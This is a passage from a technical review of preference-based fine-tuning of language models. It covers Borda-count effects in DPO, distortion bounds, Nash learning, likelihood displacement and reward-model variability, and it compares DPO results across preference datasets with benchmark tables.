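Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). The researchers treated Republicans, Democrats and everyone else as three types of rater, and estimated each group's reward for each option. When the options were sampled equally, option C had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. Option D had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others (a total variation distance of 0.2) changed which option had the highest Borda count.

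They picked this question to illustrate the effect, so their test on 1,519 questions from 19 surveys is better evidence of how common it is. Changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). In half the cases where the ranking could change, a shift of less than 0.23 was enough. For the other 80% of questions, no change in sampling altered the ranking as long as every option stayed in the sample.

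These figures are calculated from estimated rewards, and nobody trained a language model on them. Dividing people by party also hides disagreement within each party, and four survey options poorly represent the huge range of responses a model can give. Still, the figures make it plausible that sampling determines the ranking for a minority of contested questions and doesn't affect it for most others.

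### Failures that sampling does not explain

Some of the Borda count's failures occur under every sampling distribution. Shirali and colleagues call one of them mediocrity promotion. Suppose three equally common types of rater judge summaries. The first type gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the second 0, 1 and 4, and the third 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, because two of the three types prefer them in each case. DPO therefore ranks medium summaries first, although no type strongly favours them.

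Another of their examples has two responses. Most raters (90%) slightly prefer the second, with rewards of 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The other 10% find the second offensive, and their rewards are 0.5 and −10. The second response wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it, even though its average reward is −0.1 and the first's is 0.5.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. In one proof, they take any population and multiply everyone's rewards by a large number, say 1,000. They then add raters who are indifferent between all responses until the original raters are only one in 1,000. The average rewards don't change, but 99.9% of the labels are coin flips. As the number grows, the data from every population approach pure coin flips, whatever the average rewards, so in the limit an algorithm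 can do no better than guess.

### Distortion

The impossibility result concerns the exact ranking and does not give the size of the loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss with a ratio called distortion. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. Distortion is the average utility of the best available policy divided by that of the trained policy, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

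In these results, β is the temperature of the Bradley–Terry model, not the penalty in DPO. A rater with utilities u prefers x to y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). Although β is called a temperature, a higher β makes choices more consistent. If a rater picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

The bounds depend on the factor

K = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

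which is close to β/2 when β is large and about 2.34 when β is 4.6. The table gives the bounds for unlimited data, with and without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At most K²; at least about β for large β | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | K | K |
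| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least K | At least K |

To show that no method can beat K, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every pair of responses splits the raters evenly. A small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The majority gives the special response 0 and every other response a tiny utility ε. When the special response is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it, while the majority picks the other slightly more than half the time. With the right group sizes, these preferences cancel out and every win rate is exactly 50%. With β = 4.6, the special response then has 2.34 times the average utility of any other. Since the comparisons do not distinguish it from the others, a method can only guess which response it is.

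The exponential bound for RLHF and DPO has a different cause. Suppose the developer samples response c far more often than a or b, so almost all comparisons involving a or b are with c. Most raters give a, b and c utilities of 1/β, 0 and 1, while a small minority gives them 0, 1 and 0. The majority usually prefers c to a, and prefers c to b even more often, but the minority usually prefers b to c. With β = 4.6, a minority of just over 3.3% is enough to give b a higher reward than a, although a's average utility is about 6 times b's. With β = 10, a minority of 0.016% is enough, although a's average utility is about 640 times b's.

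The mistake would be harmless if the policy could switch to c, the best response. But in this construction, the reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents a large increase. Training can therefore only favor a or b, and it favors b. The damage comes from a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the model can readily produce. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, for any β, if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Delta learning data don't meet this condition, because the two responses always come from different models. However, the proof concerns specially constructed cases and does not imply that such data usually cause unbounded distortion.

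A later analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues), is more favourable to RLHF. It studies a version that limits how extreme the learned rewards can be, and finds that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the data and the reference policy, not from RLHF itself. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions are identical, distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is a theoretical reason to prefer on-policy pairs when raters disagree. A developer can estimate the mismatch before training by computing the reference policy's probabilities for the responses in the dataset.

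### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each response a single score. Each policy produces a response, and the preferred response wins. The trained policy is an equilibrium strategy, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes as one that no other policy can consistently beat. In practice, a penalty or limit keeps both policies close to the reference policy.

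Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible distortion, K, for any sampling distribution and any reference policy. This holds because the equilibrium policy must win at least half its comparisons with every available opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility, and a policy that wins that often cannot have a much lower average utility than its opponent. Sampling has no effect once there are enough data, because the game depends only on the win rate for each pair of responses, not on how often the pair occurs.

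In the three-response example, Nash learning without a KL penalty always produces response 2, because that response wins both of its head-to-head comparisons. It would always produce medium summaries for the same reason. But the method does not maximise average reward, and it would also pick the response that a tenth of raters find offensive.

Nash learning has other drawbacks as a basis for prediction. Holliday and colleagues show that Nash learning violates monotonicity when the KL penalty is below a certain bound. Monotonicity is the principle that a response should not become less likely because a rater moves it up their ranking. DPO never violates this principle. They also show that tuning with Nash learning on one batch of preferences and then another can give a different policy depending on which batch comes first. In their setting, DPO gives the same policy in either order. They study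 voting rules over a fixed set of responses and leave out how training on some responses changes a language model's probabilities for others.

### Recording who rated what

Another approach is to collect more information about the raters. Shirali and colleagues show that if a rater of each type labels every pair, a modified DPO loss converges on the policy with the highest average reward (minus the KL penalty). The loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. In their example with two types, the two raters both prefer response 1 in 0.25% of comparisons and both prefer response 2 in 0.67%. When they agree, they therefore choose response 2 73% of the time, which equals σ(1). Dividing that 1 by the number of types, 2, gives 0.5, the exact difference in average reward. But the loss discards more than 99% of these comparisons because the types disagree on them.

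Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of rater, any loss that compares responses only through their probabilities under the two policies must discard every pair on which raters disagree if it is to converge on the right answer. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data with the average. This uses all the labels, but the developer has to know each rater's type and train several models.

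They also tested the modified loss on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% with ordinary DPO to 71.7% with the modified loss, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. They simulated new labels for each training pair until all three types of rater agreed, so the test doesn't measure the effect of discarding data.

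A less demanding correction needs only pairs of labels known to come from the same person. A developer with enough of these pairs can estimate how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across raters, and adjust the DPO loss for it. In a small simulation by Shirali and colleagues, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while corrected DPO favoured the two groups of responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, so it does not guarantee the right ranking.

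If the system also knows who its users are, it can give different groups different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, and proves that every group gets the same guarantee K relative to the best single policy for that group. The guarantee improves if a group's members share a favourite. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The amount of data required is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

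### Collecting strengths of preference

Developers could also ask raters how much better one response is than the other, and average the answers for each pair. If raters reported their differences in reward accurately, the averages in the three-response example would be 0.5 for response 2 over response 1, 0.5 for response 1 over response 3, and 1 for response 2 over response 3. A single set of rewards fits all three averages exactly, so training wouldn't involve a compromise between them and sampling wouldn't affect the ranking.

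Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried this by asking raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and the raters reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted raters' answers on new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained to predict amounts. The researchers also report higher scores on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, an automated test of chat quality.

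Whitfill and Slocum focus on trade-offs between prompts, such as between correcting dangerous medical advice on one or fixing a spelling mistake on another. They treat the labels as evidence about a single preference, the developer's, and set aside how to combine different people's preferences. To make raters comparable, their method divides each rater's answers by the standard deviation of those answers. In the three-response example, scaling each type's answers to the same typical size would make response 1 win, because it shrinks type B's stronger preferences more than type A's. Using strengths of preference therefore removes the dependence on sampling, but the developer still has to decide how to compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

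### The case for depending on the data distribution

All these repairs assume that the ranking should not depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a sound evaluation must depend on these alternatives. They require that if a model always gives one response and its opponent always gives another, the model's score increases with the chance that raters prefer its response. The score must also weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often each occurs. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both requirements, namely an average of some increasing function of the chance of winning, taken over prompts and pairs of responses.

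A win rate is defined only against a particular opponent, and Zhang and Ranganath leave the choice of opponent to the developer. The Borda count is the plain win rate of a single response against the distribution D. From this point of view, the three-response example contains no error. Response 1 is better against opponents that give response 3 more than 3.7% of the time, and below that rate response 2 is better. Zhang and Ranganath also show that if all raters follow a single Bradley–Terry model, the same policy is best against every opponent.

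They point out that DPO weights comparisons by their frequency in a fixed dataset rather than by how often the trained model produces the responses, so a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. Methods that optimise win rate directly have better theoretical properties, but they did worse than expected in the experiments because they were hard to optimise.

The disagreement with Shirali and colleagues is about whether to maximize average reward or win rate. Average reward does not depend on sampling, but it cannot be identified from anonymous comparisons. Win rate can be estimated from such comparisons, but it ignores how strongly people feel and depends on the distribution of opponents. That dependence is reasonable if the developer chose the opponents for a purpose, such as beating a particular competitor, but harder to defend if they are whatever models happened to be available.

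In either case, a developer who knows the win rates can still predict the ranking by calculating every Borda count before training, and can repeat the calculation for other sampling distributions to see whether the winner changes. Real datasets rarely repeat a comparison, so the developer would first have to estimate the win rates, either by collecting repeated labels or by training a model to predict them.

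## Theory: comparisons the data leave out

Most possible comparisons never appear in a preference dataset. A prompt with 1,000 plausible responses allows 499,500 different pairs, and the Tülu 3 data contain one pair per prompt. Training on that pair also changes the probabilities of the other responses, so the tuned model has many preferences that no rater expressed. A small change in the data can greatly change these preferences, even if it barely affects the comparisons in the dataset.

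### Near-certain preferences

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that response i beats response k (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal exp(r_i − r_k). Differences in reward add up, so the odds multiply:

odds(i beats j) = odds(i beats k) × odds(k beats j).

A dataset that compares i with k and k with j therefore implies a preference between i and j, even if nobody compared them. Suppose i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 1% of the time. The odds are 99 and 1/99, and their product is 1, so i should beat j 50% of the time. If i instead beats k 99.9% of the time, those odds become 999 and the product is about 10.1, so i should beat j 91% of the time.

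In a sample of 1,000 comparisons, 99% and 99.9% differ by nine labels. When preferences are moderate, an increase of the same size has little effect on the inferred rate at which i beats j. If i beats k 80% of the time and k beats j 20% of the time, the inferred rate is again 50%, and raising the 80% to 80.9% only increases it to 51.4%.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this sensitivity affects a broad class of preference models based on differences between scores. For Bradley–Terry, they calculate that an inferred preference changes more than twice as fast as the first win rate in about 7% of all combinations of the two win rates, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%.

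These shares are reassuring only if win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in preference data they often are not. When a pair has only one label, the observed win rate is 100%, and the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows. How close the learned preference gets to certainty then depends on settings such as the learning rate and the length of training.

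Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must choose between modelling near-certain preferences faithfully, which makes inferences fragile, and weakening those preferences to make the inferences more stable. They suggest that the first option may suit models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and the second may suit general-purpose models. This advice is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that must also refuse some requests almost every time. Xu and Kankanhalli also recommend asking raters to rank three or more responses. However, their proof concerns the probability of a whole ranking, which shrinks as the ranking gets longer, so it does not show that the inferred preference between two particular responses becomes more stable.

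To test the effect on a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100%, in steps of five percentage points, and included no comparisons between the first and third. The formula predicts that the preference for the first over the third should jump from 0 to 84% at the first step. The trained models did switch from almost never preferring an animal to almost always preferring it after small changes in the data, but some of these switches happened where the formula predicts little sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and optimisation difficulties were responsible. The formula therefore explains why jumps can occur, but does not reliably predict where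 they will occur in a language model.

### Coverage

Missing comparisons do more damage when the tuned model can produce responses unlike any in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express this as a condition called global coverage. It requires a constant C such that

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt x, every response y and every policy π that the model could become. Here μ is the distribution from which the developer draws the responses in the pairs, which Song and colleagues take to be the reference policy. A language model gives every response some probability, so a finite C generally exists, but it can be enormous.

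They prove that DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order C × √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses drawn from μ. RLHF needs less coverage. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the KL penalty keeps the policy within a certain distance of the reference policy, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance.

Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose the other two are equally good, the reference policy gives each of them 50%, and β is 0.1. A policy that gives them 18% each and the third 63% has an implicit reward of −0.1 for both covered responses. That is an error of only 0.1, and the difference between the two rewards is zero, as it should be, so the DPO loss is as low as it would be for the reference policy. The third response could be arbitrarily bad.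 RLHF would avoid that response, because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates, and this penalty is infinite for a response that the reference policy never produces.

Gopalan and colleagues reply that good coverage does not guarantee a good policy. In their three-response example, DPO can lower the average reward even though the reference policy is uniform and C is therefore at most 3. The two results are compatible because the guarantee is only useful if ε is small, and a misspecified policy cannot make it small. Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO would ever produce the kind of policy in the counterexample. This can't be determined from the loss alone, because many policies have equally low loss, and which one the model reaches depends on the path of training.

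Song and colleagues propose a partial remedy called HyPO, which combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses. In a summarisation test with a 2.8B model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49.

Filling in missing comparisons can also help. In a variant of another of their examples, three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the model represents the second as halfway between the other two. (The rewards printed in the paper run in the opposite direction, which would make the third response the worst.) The data compare only the first and second. A model whose reward is linear in these representations therefore assigns the third a still higher reward. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the third response's probability rises from 33% to 99%, while the second's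 falls from 33% to 1%, even though raters nearly always chose it over the first.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. DPO and reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of the chosen responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, although it had no information about their quality.

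### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers first trained the model to give the chosen word, then applied DPO to one pair of words. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

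| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Lowest probability of chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.01, from 0.85 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.44, from 0.65 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.39, from 0.98 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.03, from 0.99 | yes |

The last case is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. In the first three cases, the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

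This follows from how a model scores words. Each word has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. In an invented example, the first coordinate measures how negative a word is, and the vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the direction is (−1, 1). Adding this to the internal state changes the scores by −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

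For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. Computing the score takes one pass of the untuned model over the dataset.

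They tested the score by training three models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in its ranking. On UltraFeedback, sets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses, and in the sets with the lowest scores that probability rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

In the most worrying result, training two models to refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and an AI judge classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model picked the winner when both responses were of the same type. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal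 rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

No pair favoured compliance over refusal. But for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one. The pairs were also on-policy, which elsewhere is a reason to expect better results, although a model that already behaves consistently tends to produce pairs of similar responses.

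Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. This worked better than keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen response a higher probability. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. The score therefore predicts, before training, which pairs will reduce the probability of their chosen responses. It does not predict which responses will become more likely, which Razin and colleagues acknowledge is hard to describe in general. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may often be harmless there.

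### Later work on displacement

Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several works that attribute it to pairs of similar responses, though they measure similarity in different ways. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) emphasises the logarithm in the loss. If a chosen response has a probability of 50%, that probability can at most double, while a rejected response can become a thousand times less likely, so training can reduce the loss mainly by suppressing the rejected response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found that an update on one pair also affects related responses in other pairs. This may make displacement worse in large datasets, but it cannot be the only cause, because a single pair was enough to produce displacement in the experiments with single words.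 *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward.

Proposed remedies change either the loss or the way training uses the pairs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the chosen responses mostly kept their probability when the loss included an SFT term. The study did not repeat the training without the term, so its results do not show how much the term helped. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of divergence, each defined by a function f of the ratio of new to old probability. The paper proves that a loss can resist displacement only if f has its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. For the KL penalty, f(t) = t log t, which has its minimum at about 0.37, so ordinary DPO does not meet this condition. A new loss that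 meets it reduced displacement in experiments, but the paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them but trains on them differently. In tests with LLaMA-3-8B tuned on UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two earlier remedies, one of which was adding an SFT term. Pairs with a high CHES score may therefore be ones that ordinary DPO handles badly but another method could still use.

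The harm also depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that earlier studies found DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so when training lowers the probability of a correct answer, the lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

### Reward models that agree on the test set

In RLHF, the reward model has to predict the missing comparisons, and training it twice on the same pairs can give different results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the results differ. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward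 models per size for each task.

On held-out preference pairs about summaries and helpful dialogue, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points. Their scores differed much more on new responses. More than half the time, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest score to different responses out of 16. Some of these responses could be equally good, but reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the top-scored responses significantly lower scores. The differences grew during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak, because the policy moved towards responses that its own reward model scored highly.

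Averaging several reward models improved the choice of summaries from a set of candidates. With the largest reward models, the win rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for five from the same pretraining run, and 90% for five from different runs. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the reward models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved that if a group of reward models has a common bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that is best for the biased reward.

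One of these shared errors would have been very hard to find by reading the pairs. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were lists, so the labels showed no overall preference for lists. After RLHF with three of the five reward models, or with the average of all five, about half of all responses were lists.

A reward model's preferences depend partly on the pretrained model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama initially favour words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favour words related to communion, or connection with others. More preference data reduces this difference, but the difference can persist even with very large amounts of data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that reward models also slightly favour text written by the model they were built on.

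Accuracy is also an incomplete guide because it ignores how far apart the reward model's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that RLHF makes slow progress if the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. To test this, they trained five reward models on data in which between 0 and 100% of the prompts had on-policy pairs. The one trained only on off-policy pairs was the most accurate on off-policy pairs, at 76%, but its scores for the policy's own responses varied least. After one pass of RLHF over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with this variation and at −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to an artificial reward model they added to the comparison, which ranked every pair correctly but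 gave the responses similar scores. In a further test with public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

### Variation between repeated runs

Results from 2026 suggest that DPO itself adds little variation between runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures on three language models, with three random seeds and eleven mixes of training data, and scored the models' agreement with Democratic positions. For all three models, this score varied less between seeds after DPO than after any other procedure, including SFT. Reinforcement learning may add variation because the model samples its own responses during training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to describe its own internal states and repeated the training with five seeds. DPO improved one quality score by an average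 of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

These measures are narrow, and stable scores on them do not guarantee stable behaviour elsewhere. The reward models in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues also had stable scores on their test data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning without preference pairs, found that changing only the seed moved benchmark scores about twice as much as the usual error bars imply, because those bars account only for the choice of test questions. If an experiment trains only one model on each of two preference datasets, a small difference between the models could likewise come from the seed instead of the data.

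## Experiments that hold the method fixed and change the data

The most direct way to measure the effect of preference data is to tune one model several times with identical settings and change only the dataset. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, using DPO and five public datasets: the Tülu 3 preference data, which they call TuluDPO; the ORPO mix, a general collection of about 40,000 pairs; UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, which focus on helpful answers; and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the same SFT, tuned each separately on every dataset, and scored the results on 14 benchmarks. The table shows the average score and the scores on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

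| Preference data | Llama, average | Llama, ARC | Llama, HumanEval | Qwen, average | Qwen, ARC | Qwen, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 54.95 | 57.93 | 56.55 | 59.22 | 72.66 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 57.93 | 67.24 | 59.56 | 60.32 | 80.49 |
| ORPO mix | 52.09 | 56.91 | 64.63 | 58.52 | 60.07 | 78.66 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 56.91 | 61.59 | 58.39 | 60.32 | 76.05 |
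| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 54.52 | 59.15 | 57.02 | 59.64 | 76.27 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 45.05 | 70.68 | 58.11 | 59.56 | 84.54 |

Every dataset raised both averages, but some individual scores fell. The code-only data left Llama's average almost unchanged, yet its individual scores moved by 4.8 points on average, some up and some down. HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 12.8 points and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 9.3. ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, fell by 9.9 points, and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, fell by 7.0 and 6.5. On Qwen, the same data raised HumanEval by 11.9 points and barely changed ARC-Challenge. Someone reading the dataset could have predicted the coding gains, but not that one of the two models would get much worse at science questions.

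The scores have no measure of spread, but the size of the tests allows a rough check. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. A fall of 9.9 points is much larger than that, even if variation between seeds doubles the standard error. The 0.13-point difference between the ORPO mix and UltraFeedback on Qwen is too small to distinguish from noise.

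Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Training on TuluDPO gave the highest average score of the five datasets on all eight models, so a developer could have picked it after testing on any one of them. The ranking of the other four datasets varied between models. The ORPO mix, for example, came second on three models and last on two, including SmolLM-3-3B, whose average it lowered from 46.61 to 45.69.

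The datasets also differ in size, which makes it hard to say why one gives better results than another. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO mix and 17% of TuluDPO, yet training on TuluDPO gave higher scores on the MATH benchmark. (The ORPO mix did better on GSM8K, which has easier problems.) Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics pairs may matter more than their share. By these shares, TuluDPO has about 46,000 mathematics pairs and the ORPO mix about 12,000. However, they also give TuluDPO's mathematics share as 5.3% elsewhere, which would reduce its count to about 14,000 and nearly remove the difference. Training on equal-sized samples of each dataset would be a better test of the explanation.

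### Checking the labels

Djuhera and colleagues also scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In four of the five datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for the code data, where errors are easier to see. They conclude that the wrong response is often marked as chosen and that this harms training.

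The audit is weaker evidence of bad labels than it looks, because when two judges disagree, either may be wrong, or the responses may be about equally good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time, so agreement of 70–80% is not unusually low.

They also tested the effect of changing a similar share of labels by having GPT-4o relabel one of their delta learning datasets. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the original labels, which always favour the larger model's response. A model trained on the original labels averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, and one trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9. The averages were close, but with the new labels the TruthfulQA score rose from 57.7 to 62.4 and responses grew by about 200 characters. The added length probably explains a lower score on AlpacaEval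 2, a version of the chat test that corrects for length.

### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues used these reward scores to build a smaller dataset, UltraMix, from all five datasets. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, first rated the quality and difficulty of every prompt. They kept pairs whose prompt was rated good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and whose chosen response had a higher reward score than the rejected one. They then dropped the quarter of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, or the lowest four-fifths for the code data, and removed duplicates, which left 170,000 pairs.

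On Llama, this first version did worse than TuluDPO on coding, MATH and instruction-following. They therefore added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high reward scores but only average prompts. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. With UltraMix, Llama averaged 56.04 and Qwen 62.05, which is 2.1 and 2.5 points more than with TuluDPO. On the six other models, UltraMix led by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

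Because the researchers revised the recipe after seeing scores on the same benchmarks, the final results probably overstate how well filtering would work on new tests. The recipe's first version gives a more cautious estimate. It beat TuluDPO on six of the eight models, by less than a point each time, and lost on the other two. Some of the final version's leads on single benchmarks are also small. On HumanEval, for example, it leads TuluDPO on Llama by 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 problems.

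Adding the last 3,000 pairs, only 1.6% of the dataset, raised the average score on all eight models and 13 of the 14 individual scores on both Llama and Qwen. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. If the effect is real, a very small change to the data can improve skills that the added pairs do not target. Repeated runs and a comparison with 3,000 randomly chosen pairs would show whether the choice of these particular pairs caused the gains.

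### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Whole datasets differ in many ways at once. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports experiments that change one side of the pair at a time. The researchers started from the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT. For each prompt, they collected five responses and ranked them by the scores of a 27B reward model. In one series of datasets, the chosen response was always the best of the five and the rejected one varied. In the other, the rejected response was always the worst and the chosen one varied. The table gives results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three seeds. The last column is the mean score on MMLU (knowledge), IFEval (instruction-following), TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

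| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses dominates. The AlpacaEval 2 results clearly support this, since changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. On the other four benchmarks, the two changes moved the score by 2.9 and 2.2 points, so neither side dominated. With 4,603 prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the quality of the chosen responses again mattered much more than that of the rejected ones on AlpacaEval 2, and also on the other four benchmarks (2.4 points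 compared with at most 0.5). But every mix from this dataset raised the AlpacaEval 2 score and lowered the IFEval score, in the worst case from 74.3 to 66.5, so a developer who checked only AlpacaEval 2 would have missed the drop.

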